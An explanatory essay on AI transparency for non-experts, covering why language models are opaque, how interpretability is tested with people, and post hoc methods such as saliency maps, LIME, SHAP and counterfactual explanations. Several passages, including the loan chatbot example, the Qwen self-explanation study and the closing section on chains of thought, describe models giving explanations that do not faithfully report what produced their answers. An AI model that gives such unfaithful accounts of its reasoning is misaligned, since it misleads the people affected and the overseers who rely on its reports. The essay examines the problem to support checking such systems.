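# Transparent and understandable AI: what it would take for non-experts to inspect a system

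## What makes an AI system opaque, and what transparency means

Transparency, in artificial intelligence (AI), means access to the facts about a system: its parts, the data that went into it, its rules, its test results and how people use it. People ask for it because AI systems now affect decisions that matter to them. A lender may use one to set the terms of a loan, and a judge or doctor may consult one about bail or a diagnosis. The people affected are usually non-experts, meaning they have no training in machine learning, and so are many of the officials and journalists who would like to check the systems on their behalf.

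A system is opaque to a non-expert when she cannot find out how it works, or when she has all the facts but cannot follow them. Transparency addresses the first problem but may not help at all with the second, because of how language models, the systems behind chatbots, work.

### How a language model produces text

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model. One of its examples is the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has its own way of splitting text. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, "Colosseum" alone becomes four tokens.

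The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each computing a new version of it. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. At every layer, the computation for a token can also use the activations of earlier tokens, but not later ones. This is how information about "Colosseum" reaches the final "of", where the model predicts the next token. After the last layer, one more step converts the activation at that position into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software then picks a likely one, here "Rome".

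All of that happens in one run of the model, which produces one token. To get the next token, the software appends "Rome" to the prompt and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a chat window hides this by presenting the reply as one block of finished text.

The weights are numbers that determine how each activation turns into the next. They stay the same until someone trains the model further, while the activations change with every prompt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. Each token produces one activation per layer, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers, so a single token produces 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers. At the paper's rate of 3.94 characters of English per token, a page of 2,000 characters produces more than 330 million.

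In ordinary software, a programmer who wants to refuse any loan above a third of the applicant's income writes a line of code for that rule, and a colleague can find the line, read it and change it. Nobody writes the weights of a neural network this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed the network examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The developers choose the architecture, the data and the learning algorithm, but not the final values of the weights. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) argues that in this sense they do not wholly determine how the model solves the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The 70 billion weights contain no line about the Colosseum, and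 no variable names or comments that explain what they do.

Training alone does not make a model opaque. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, allow that a small trained model may be transparent because of its size. A hand-written program, on the other hand, can have more lines than anyone will ever read.

### A scorecard, an open model and a chatbot

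Suppose a lender uses a paper scorecard to decide who gets a loan. Applicants get 20 points for two years or more in the same job, 25 for a year without a missed payment and 15 for savings worth three months' rent, and they need 50 to qualify. An applicant with the job and the savings but a recent missed payment scores 35 and gets no loan. She can add up the points herself, see that she lost 25 for the missed payment, and work out that a year of punctual payments would bring her to 60.

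Apertus is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. It comes from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025) describes the larger of the two original versions, which has 70 billion weights in the same 80 layers of 8,192 numbers as Meta's model and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. For the current version, described in *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) released nearly everything one could ask for: the weights, the training data, the code, the training recipes and the charter of values behind the model's behaviour. Non-experts already rely on Apertus. EPFL's release announcement, also titled *Apertus 1.5* (2026), mentions a translation service in the canton of Ticino and a Basel newsroom, Bajour, that uses a tool built on the model to search parliamentary transcripts.

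The last system is a closed chatbot. The company keeps the weights, data and instructions on its own servers, and the user sees only a text box. The system includes more than a model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as combining several models of different sizes with content processing, web access and a chat interface. If a user asks such a chatbot why it advised against a loan, it will produce a clear, courteous explanation. But the same process generates both the explanation and the advice, one token per run, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the advice.

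### Three causes of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, *How the machine 'thinks'*, separated three causes of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on AI in medicine, calls them intentional concealment (secrecy), technical illiteracy (the reader's lack of training) and cognitive mismatch (a scale and form of computation that people cannot follow). The distinction matters because a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

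When a system is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, the remedy is disclosure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will offend again. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret. When a defendant's challenge reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the judges could not verify the method, but they let courts keep using the tool with written warnings, as long as it was not the deciding factor. Rost argues that the method is ordinary statistics, which any reviewer with statistical training could assess if the company disclosed it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes that secrecy can be hard to remove and that in some cases people may not want it removed. Lenders, for example, have a reason to keep their scoring methods secret,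 because an applicant who knows exactly how a score works may be able to game it. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) discuss this concern in *Interpretable to Whom?*.

Readers who lack training need either lessons or someone who can interpret the system for them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which draws on a similar division by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, notes that governments and judges can deal with one form of opacity by calling in experts. An expert would help with COMPAS, for example, once its method was public. But experts can explain only what they understand themselves.

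That condition fails at scale. Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimization in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Apertus is a clear example because its makers have removed the secrecy. A trained reader who spent one second on each of its 70 billion weights would need about 2,200 years without sleep, or more than 6,600 years working eight hours a day. The model performs roughly one multiplication per weight for every token it processes, so following the arithmetic for a ten-token prompt, at one multiplication a second, would take about 22,000 years. Further disclosure would not shorten the job. Reading the 15 trillion tokens of the original training data at one token a second would add about 475,000 years. Developers would have replaced the model long before then. Wood and Rebera note that some systems are retrained within weeks or months, too fast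 for a full review.

A computer can read all the weights in moments, so the 2,200-year estimate rules out only reading by hand. The deeper difficulty is that a complete list of weights is the wrong kind of knowledge for most questions, however fast one reads it. Zednik points out that the weights interact, so even someone who knows every value can hardly predict what the model will do with a given input. He adds that networks often learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual weights. Thomas Fel, who studied vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, says of the weights in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." He prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box".

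The developers of Apertus have full access and expertise, so they are as well placed as anyone to understand its models. Yet Xu and colleagues write, "We do not claim to understand the internal behavior of the released models." They explain that their benchmarks measure how often failures occur but not why.

When a system is opaque because of its scale, one remedy is research that finds larger, meaningful units inside the model, and another is to use a system small enough to follow. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposes a third, which is to equip systems to explain themselves, and recommends it both for opacity caused by scale and for opacity caused by lack of training. This seems sound for lack of training, because an expert can compare the explanation with the system. When the obstacle is scale, nobody can make that comparison by reading the system, so the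 explanation itself also needs to be tested.

Wood and Rebera go further, arguing that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. That looks too strong, at least as a claim about every part of a model. Nobody can follow the whole of the smaller Apertus model, but people have found out particular things about it. For example, Xu and colleagues report a simple detector that uses the model's activations to pick up a collapse into repetition before it shows in the text.

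### Notions that come apart

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found no clear line between "explainability" and "interpretability" in the literature or among practitioners, though in 10 of 15 interviews people took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) calls interpretability an inherent quality of the model, often aimed at experts or auditors. Tomsett and colleagues instead define it as the degree to which a person gains information from a system and can use it. *GFGE* (2026) also defines it relative to an observer, because two people may take different meanings from the same display. If interpretability is a property of the model alone, a company can certify a model as interpretable without asking anyone who has to read it.

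One view defines interpretability relative to the observer, as the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is an account, addressed to someone, of why a system gave an output. A person understands a system when they can answer new questions about it, such as what it would do with a different input. A system is inspectable if a person can put their own questions to it and check the answers.

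Each of these can occur without the others. Apertus is transparent, but no one can follow it from input to output. If the lender keeps the scorecard secret, it is not transparent, but anyone with access to it can follow it just as easily. The chatbot gives explanations on request but offers nothing else on the list. A clerk who has used the scorecard for ten years may understand it thoroughly even if nobody ever explained it to her.

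The scorecard also shows how inspection differs from transparency, though the two are easy to confuse. If the lender pins the card to the wall but refuses to tell applicants how many points the clerk gave them, the rules are public but an applicant still can't check her own case. If the lender instead keeps the card in a drawer but lets an auditor submit as many invented applications as she likes, she can submit two that differ only in a missed payment, compare the results, and learn something reliable about the card without seeing it.

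### Understandable to whom, about what

Zednik builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Which elements are relevant depends on what she is trying to explain, so no system is opaque or understandable in itself. Tomsett and colleagues make the same point about interpretability and sort the people involved with a machine-learning system by role. Both papers use the example of a system that scores loan applicants, and most of the questions below come from that example.

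| Who asks | What they ask | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which internal quantities drive the score, and what happens if I change them? | Weights and learned representations |
| Auditor | Does a foreign birthplace raise the risk score? | The link the system has learned between birthplace and risk |
| User (a bank employee) | In what format do I enter a date of birth? Is 0.794 a high risk? | The input format and the meaning of the scale |
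| Affected person (the applicant) | Which facts about me led to the refusal, and can I change or contest them? | The factors that counted in her case |

Only the developer's question requires looking at the system's internal workings. Zednik observes that for several of the others, making a system transparent means "looking out" at the world the data came from. For example, an applicant can get a complete answer from the paper scorecard, but an auditor who wants to know whether it disadvantages people born abroad cannot, because birthplace does not appear on it. Years in the same job may correlate with birthplace, but she needs the records of past applicants to check. Apertus is also transparent for some questions and not others. An editor at Bajour says in EPFL's announcement that "we know what we're building on", which is a fair claim about the origin of the model and its data. But the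 newsroom knows no more about why the model picked out one speech over another than it would with a closed model.

Sorting people by role is a little crude, since an applicant may also be a statistician. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) therefore also considers people's goals and tasks. For example, someone who wants to contest a decision and someone deciding whether to act on the system's output both have the task of detecting discrimination, but they may need the evidence in different forms.

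The people who supply the answers also have goals. Adrian Weller's *Transparency* (2017) lists debugging a system, challenging a decision, and making users comfortable enough to keep using the system. The chatbot's courteous paragraph about the loan could make the reader comfortable even if it were false, and the reader has nothing to check it against.

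## How to tell whether someone understands a system

An applicant's confidence that she understands a chatbot's advice about her loan is poor evidence that she does. It is better to test her with a task she could fail. The choice of task depends on what understanding a system involves.

### Three senses of a transparent model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine learning researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated three properties that might make a model transparent, by which he meant that a person can grasp its mechanism, not just access facts about it.

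A model is simulatable, in Lipton's strict sense, if a person can take an input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A person can do this for the paper scorecard, but would need thousands of years for Apertus. Lipton points out that simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. A linear model multiplies each fact about a case by a fixed number and adds up the results. That is easy to do by hand with three facts but impractical with a hundred thousand, so a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very large linear model.

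A model is decomposable if each input, number and calculation has a plain meaning. On the scorecard, a year without a missed payment is worth 25 points. A single number in an Apertus activation has no such meaning. But plain meanings can mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

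Algorithmic transparency, the last of the three, concerns the procedure that trained the model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. They can't prove this for deep neural networks, so Apertus fails here too, even though its makers published the training code and anyone can rerun it. Thelack of a proof matters for the scorecard only if the lender calculated the points from past loans. The term has since taken on another meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model algorithmically transparent when the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny, which is true of Apertus but not of the closed chatbot.

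The chatbot fails all three by Lipton's definitions. Yet anyone who asks it for a pancake recipe can predict that the answer will include flour and eggs. So people can predict some of what a system does without being able to calculate any of it. Most experimenters now use "simulatability" for this looser ability to work out a model's output for a new input.

### From definitions to tests

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that researchers judged interpretability largely by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in the resources they require and in how much they prove.

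In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding kind, real users do the real task. For the loan scorecard, bank staff would handle actual files with and without the card in view, and researchers would count the errors they caught. Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but simplifies the task, so volunteers might work through invented applications. In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of lines on the card, without involving users or volunteers. This takes less work, but a short card that nobody can follow would still get a good score. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend it mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already shown to be understandable.

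Experiments with people need tasks with right and wrong answers. Four are useful, and the scorecard gives an example of each:

- Predict an output, such as the refused applicant's 35 points.
- Say what change would alter the output, such as her year of punctual payments.
- Spot an error. A clerk has given 35 points to someone who never missed a payment, and a person who understands the card notices.
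- Correct the system. Asked to make the card stop penalising people who recently changed jobs, she changes the right line and can say who else will now qualify.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the first task forward simulation and the second counterfactual simulation. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) shows how simple such a test can be. Survey participants answered multiple-choice questions about the output of a mathematical formula, then questions about what the formula would do as one variable moved through a range. The second set of questions tested decomposability.

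To find out whether an explanation or display helps, researchers compare predictions made with and without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The person sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new one. She then predicts again with an explanation of the original answer in front of her. The difference is the simulation gain:

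simulation gain = accuracy with the aid − accuracy without the aid

A gain of zero means that the aid made no difference to prediction, and a negative gain means that it misled people.

A positive gain on one task can hide a loss on another. Suppose a lender's software decides 100 applications, and volunteers predict each decision, first without and then with a display of the points the software awards. They also say whether each decision looks wrong. The software handles ten of the applications badly because of typing errors. For example, one form says that a 30-year-old applicant has held the same job for 40 years, and the software awards the points for steady employment.

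| Task | Without the display | With the display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the software's decision | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | +0.20 |
| Spot the bad decisions | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | −0.30 |

These invented numbers are consistent with each other. With the display, a volunteer sees that 40 years in a job earns 20 points and correctly predicts that the software will approve the application. Without it, she looks at the form itself and may notice the applicant's age. The simulation gain counts her correct prediction as a success even though the decision is bad.

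### Visible formulas and missed mistakes

Something close to this happened in a set of experiments with 3,800 people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked laypeople to estimate what flats on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with a linear model to help them. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

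price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used eight facts about each flat. For each version, the researchers showed the formula to some participants and hid it from others, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. On the ordinary flats, both versions gave the same rounded predictions, so differences between the four groups came from the presentation alone.

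In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then judged twelve new ones. For each new flat, participants who had a model guessed its prediction, saw the prediction and then estimated the real price. As the researchers expected, people who could see the two-fact formula were best at guessing the predictions (p < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times). But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. On ordinary flats, participants would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model.

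The researchers included the last two flats because the model overprices them. Its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One was a real flat with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-fact model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. Participants without a model estimated its price best, and those who could see a formula made worse estimates than those who could not. The researchers invented the other flat, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, and participants who saw a formula again stayed closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003).

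A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In both, participants who saw the eight-fact formula did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, participants instead estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. This time a visible formula did not make them worse at correcting the mistakes.

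Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had drawn attention away from the flat. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-fact model, half the participants saw a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less than people who didn't when there was no message, but the two groups didn't differ significantly when the message appeared.

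They call the cause information overload, which seems a little strong for a formula with three numbers. Perhaps people who could see the formula checked its arithmetic, which was correct, and thought less about whether anyone would pay for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat. The warning would help in either case because it showed people where to look.

The experiments cover one kind of model and one task, and they don't show that a visible formula is useless for finding errors. The researchers designed the trap flats by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for a bathroom. They had time and were looking for a weakness, while each participant had twelve flats to work through for a fixed fee of $2.50.

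### Feeling that one understands

People's answers about whether they understand a system are unreliable, even for household objects, as the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they had to write out, step by step, how each part causes the next to move, answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated themselves again.

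Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it, and called the earlier overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things.

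*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Language encourages this confusion, since someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. A person who uses a chatbot every day may likewise mistake knowing how to phrase requests for knowing how the system works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI. If so, a chatbot that answers every question about itself could make the illusion of understanding worse.

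### Predicting language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured both confidence and accuracy. They asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, would answer yes-or-no questions. Volunteers saw a question with the model's answer, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", and then predicted its answer to a variation, such as the same question about a sports car. When they also saw the model's own explanation, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Guessing would have got about half right.

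Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model. Their evidence from human volunteers is weak, since a difference of two percentage points in a small sample could easily be chance. Their case studies are more informative. An explanation helped when it named a rule that also covered the second question. Some explanations misled volunteers by being persuasive about something else. One volunteer read that the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

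Most of the evidence on this question comes from experiments in which a second language model makes the predictions, because volunteers are slow and expensive. Hong and Roth also ran that version and found much larger gains, about 0.30 for a weaker predicting model and 0.15 for a stronger one. But when people and a model judged the same items, their predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, which is weak support for substituting a model for people on yes-or-no questions.

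Results with newer models are not clearly better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five models as predictors, the strongest being Anthropic's Opus 4.8, to test explanations from two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, and the new explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones. The confident, specific claims in these explanations about what would change the answer were often false.

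Predictions are also easier to score when a model answers yes or no than when it writes a paragraph, because nobody can list every paragraph it might write. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) deals with this by breaking the prediction into single pieces of information and checking which of them appear in the model's actual text.

People did far better in an experiment that offered no explanations. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts from a social media site, ranked by one of 25 methods. Participants studied the feed, practised with feedback and predicted which of two new posts the method would rank higher. Some methods were trivial to compute, such as counting likes, while others used a language model, GPT-4o, to rate each post's writing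 quality.

The researchers expected people to succeed only when a method met three conditions: its concept came readily to mind, the concept was a single idea, and the method applied it as the person would. As expected, participants could predict even a language model's rankings when all three conditions held, but did little better than guess when one failed. Counting first-person pronouns takes a few lines of code but fails the first condition, because the idea doesn't occur to people looking at a political feed.

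This explains why the pancake recipe is easy to predict. The user consults her own idea of a pancake, and the chatbot's output happens to match it. She learns nothing about where the two would differ, which is what someone checking a loan decision needs to know. A chatbot also does many unrelated things, so no single idea covers its behaviour. Displays of a model's internal state might help where its own explanations don't, but Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that most existing displays serve expert auditors.

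### Whether people need to understand the systems that affect them

All this testing matters more if people have a claim to understand the systems in question. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. Some AI systems make or shape decisions that can seriously harm a person, such as the refusal of a loan or of bail.
2. A person whom such a decision may have wronged should be able to contest it.
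3. To contest it, she needs to know what it rested on.
4. Figures for the system's overall performance cannot tell her that.
5. Nobody else can be relied on to find out and act for her.

It follows that she needs to understand the system herself.

On the third premise, Lipton writes that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it makes claims that could turn out false and there is a way to change the decision if they do. "You missed a payment in March" makes a claim of this kind, but "your overall profile was weak" does not. On the fourth premise, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want explanations when they cannot state everything they want from a system as a measurable goal. For example, a lender can measure how many borrowers repay but cannot list in advance every way of treating an applicant unfairly.

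They also accept that many systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Their examples are software that sorts mail by postal code and software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

The fifth premise is the weakest. People routinely rely on doctors, lawyers and auditors, and someone with a competent and independent advocate may not need to understand the system herself. Without this premise, the argument still shows that either she or her advocate must understand it.

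The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people rarely want interpretability itself. They want decisions that are accurate, justified and free of discrimination, and there are often more direct ways to check for those. An auditor who suspects a lender of bias against people born abroad can compare approval rates for similar foreign-born and native-born applicants without examining how the model works.

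For a suspicion that specific, Krishnan seems right, and the comparison is better evidence than looking inside the system. The best reply is that an auditor can run such a test only for a harm somebody has thought of. Someone who reads the scorecard may find a line they would never have thought to test for. The flat-price researchers found the weakness involving bathrooms this way, and say it would have been much harder to find with a hidden formula.

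In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London bases his objection on examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs helped. London thinks we should likewise ask whether careful testing has shown a medical AI system to be accurate and reliable.

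A model can be accurate on past records and still dangerous to use. Lipton describes one that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The records showed fewer deaths among them because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. London can answer that a proper clinical trial would expose the problem, and it probably would, but patients in the trial would be harmed. Someone who could read the model might object before the trial began. The comparison with drugs also has a limit. A patient takes lithium to get better, so evidence that it works is most of what she needs, but a lender doesn't answer a rejected applicant's complaint by showing that its decisions are good on average.

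John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), object that people are opaque too. No judge can describe what her neurons did, and the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her decision. They argue that asking more of a machine would be a double standard. Lipton concedes that humans exhibit none of his three forms of transparency.

This objection succeeds against a demand to follow every calculation. But people can rely on more than a judge's reasons. They share most of her concepts, which Popowski and colleagues say makes behaviour predictable, and they have long experience of how judges go wrong. A model's mistakes can be stranger. Lipton mentions image classifiers that misread a picture after a change too small for a person to see. A defendant can also appeal, and a higher court can test the judge's reasons against the record.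 To meet the same standard as a judge, an AI system must give reasons that survive a comparable check, and explanations that improve people's and models' predictions by two points or not at all have not done so.

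## Explanations added to a system that stays opaque

A lender whose scoring model nobody can follow can still give applicants reasons by adding a step that explains each decision. These explanations leave the model as opaque as before. Researchers call them post hoc, meaning "after the fact", because they come after the output.

An applicant who reads such an explanation can tell whether it is persuasive, but finding out whether it is faithful takes an experiment. If the explanation attributes the decision to a missed payment, someone can delete the missed payment from the application and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. To test for omissions, researchers can introduce an influence, confirm that it changed the output, and check whether the explanation mentions it. They can also scramble the model's weights. If the explanation stays the same, it had little to do with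 the model.

### Highlighted inputs

A saliency map colours the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, such as the pixels of a photograph. Many methods calculate the colours from the gradient, which measures how far the output would move if one input changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with a model that has only two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

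Here the gradient is the two weights. If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.5, a small change in the first input moves the output six times as far as the same change in the second, so the first gets the stronger colour. For an image classifier, software does the same with each pixel.

The 2018 paper is best known for two tests. The researchers replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers in one, and in the other they trained a model on randomly labeled images, so that a handwritten zero might be labeled "seven". Neither model has learned anything sensible, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that only two of the methods fully passed. Most of the others highlighted a handwritten zero much the same way even when the model could only guess. A viewer would probably have found those maps convincing, because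 a person would also look at the strokes of the zero.

Three years later, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in reply that the choice of task had confounded the results. On images built with two objects, only one of which determined the label, two gradient methods (vanilla and guided backpropagation) highlighted the right object. The paper accepted that a map must depend on the model, but pointed out that the correct map is generally unknown. Passing the tests shows only that a method's maps depend on the model.

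People also infer more from the maps than the maps show. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which users assumed that highlighted regions caused an output when the model had not relied on them. Even a good map has this problem, because it shows which parts of an X-ray the model was sensitive to but not what it detected there.

### Shares of the credit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME that works with any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain how a classifier sorted a message, LIME makes many copies of the message with words deleted at random and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The linear model assigns a number to each of a handful of words, and those numbers are the explanation.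 As a formula:

explanation = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier and g is a candidate linear model. L measures how badly g imitates f, πₓ gives more weight to copies close to the message x, and Ω penalises g for using too many words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" group. Despite its high accuracy, the classifier had learned patterns specific to that collection of messages and would have failed elsewhere. The paper also reports that non-experts who used LIME could pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data, and could greatly improve a bad one by changing what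 it used as evidence. LIME seems to work well for finding crude flaws of this kind.

LIME has limits, some of which Ribeiro and colleagues state themselves. If a model behaves in complicated ways even for inputs very close to the original, no linear model will imitate it well. Deleting pieces of the input may also fail to show what the model relies on. For example, a model may classify every sepia photograph as "retro", but greying out patches cannot reveal a rule about the overall tint. LIME also deletes words at random, so its explanation depends partly on which altered copies it happens to make. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in the results.

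LIME's numbers also don't have to add up to the output they explain. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method whose numbers do. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each input as a player and the payout as the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

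Suppose a lender's model scores applicants out of 100, and the average score is 60. An applicant with a low income and a missed payment gets 20, so there are 40 points to account for. To see what each fact contributes, the software works out the average score when it fixes only some of her facts and fills in the rest from other applicants. With only her income fixed, the average is 50. With only the missed payment fixed, it is 40. Her income then takes off 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so the order matters. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

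| Order | Change due to income | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 → 50 = −10 | 50 → 20 = −30 |
| Missed payment first | 40 → 20 = −20 | 60 → 40 = −20 |
| Shapley value | −15 | −25 |

The two values add up to −40, as they should, but the applicant could easily misread them. With her missed payment still on file, replacing her income with other applicants' incomes would raise her score by 20 points on average, from 20 to 40, rather than by the 15 points that the −15 for income might suggest. The values also don't show whether a different income or a record without the missed payment would have got her the loan.

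The number of combinations to evaluate grows from four with two facts to more than a million with 20. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. SHAP therefore approximates them, and its general-purpose version assumes that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Real applications routinely violate the first assumption. Software that combines one applicant's age with another's work history will eventually score a 30-year-old with 40 years in the same job, and the model's output for that impossible applicant becomes part of the explanation.

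### The smallest change that would have altered the decision

The applicant may care less about how much each fact counted towards the decision than about what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what facts would have had to be different, with everything else unchanged, for the model to return another result. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest such change. In the paper's example, an applicant learns that the lender refused her because she earns £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

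A program can find that change by searching for the altered facts x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

where x is her actual application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one and y is the score she needs. The first term is large when the altered application misses the target, and d measures how far it is from the real one. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y.

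The choice of d affects the advice. Suppose the applicant also owes £2,000 on a credit card, and would get the loan if she either earned £15,000 more, bringing her income to £45,000, or cleared the debt. Clearing the debt is the much smaller change in pounds. But a program may divide each change by the typical difference between applicants. If their incomes typically differ by £10,000 and their card debts by £1,000, the distances are 15,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5 for income and 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2 for debt, so the advice will be to earn more. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals and taking into account which facts they can change. They also note that changing one fact alone may be unrealistic, since a large rise in income usually comes with a new job.

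This is the easiest of the methods so far for a non-expert to check. Anyone who can submit an application can submit the altered one and see whether the decision changes, without access to the model's weights or the lender's method. The explanation also doesn't imply that the model's behaviour is sensible. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. If a lender's model favoured Capricorns, "you would have got the loan if you had been born in January" would be a faithful and useful explanation.

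### A model's own account

An explanation that a language model gives after its answer is not guaranteed to be faithful to how the model produced that answer. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. There is more reason to expect this reasoning to be faithful, because each token of it becomes part of the model's input for the next token and so can affect the answer. But a model can also compute things in its activations that never appear in the text.

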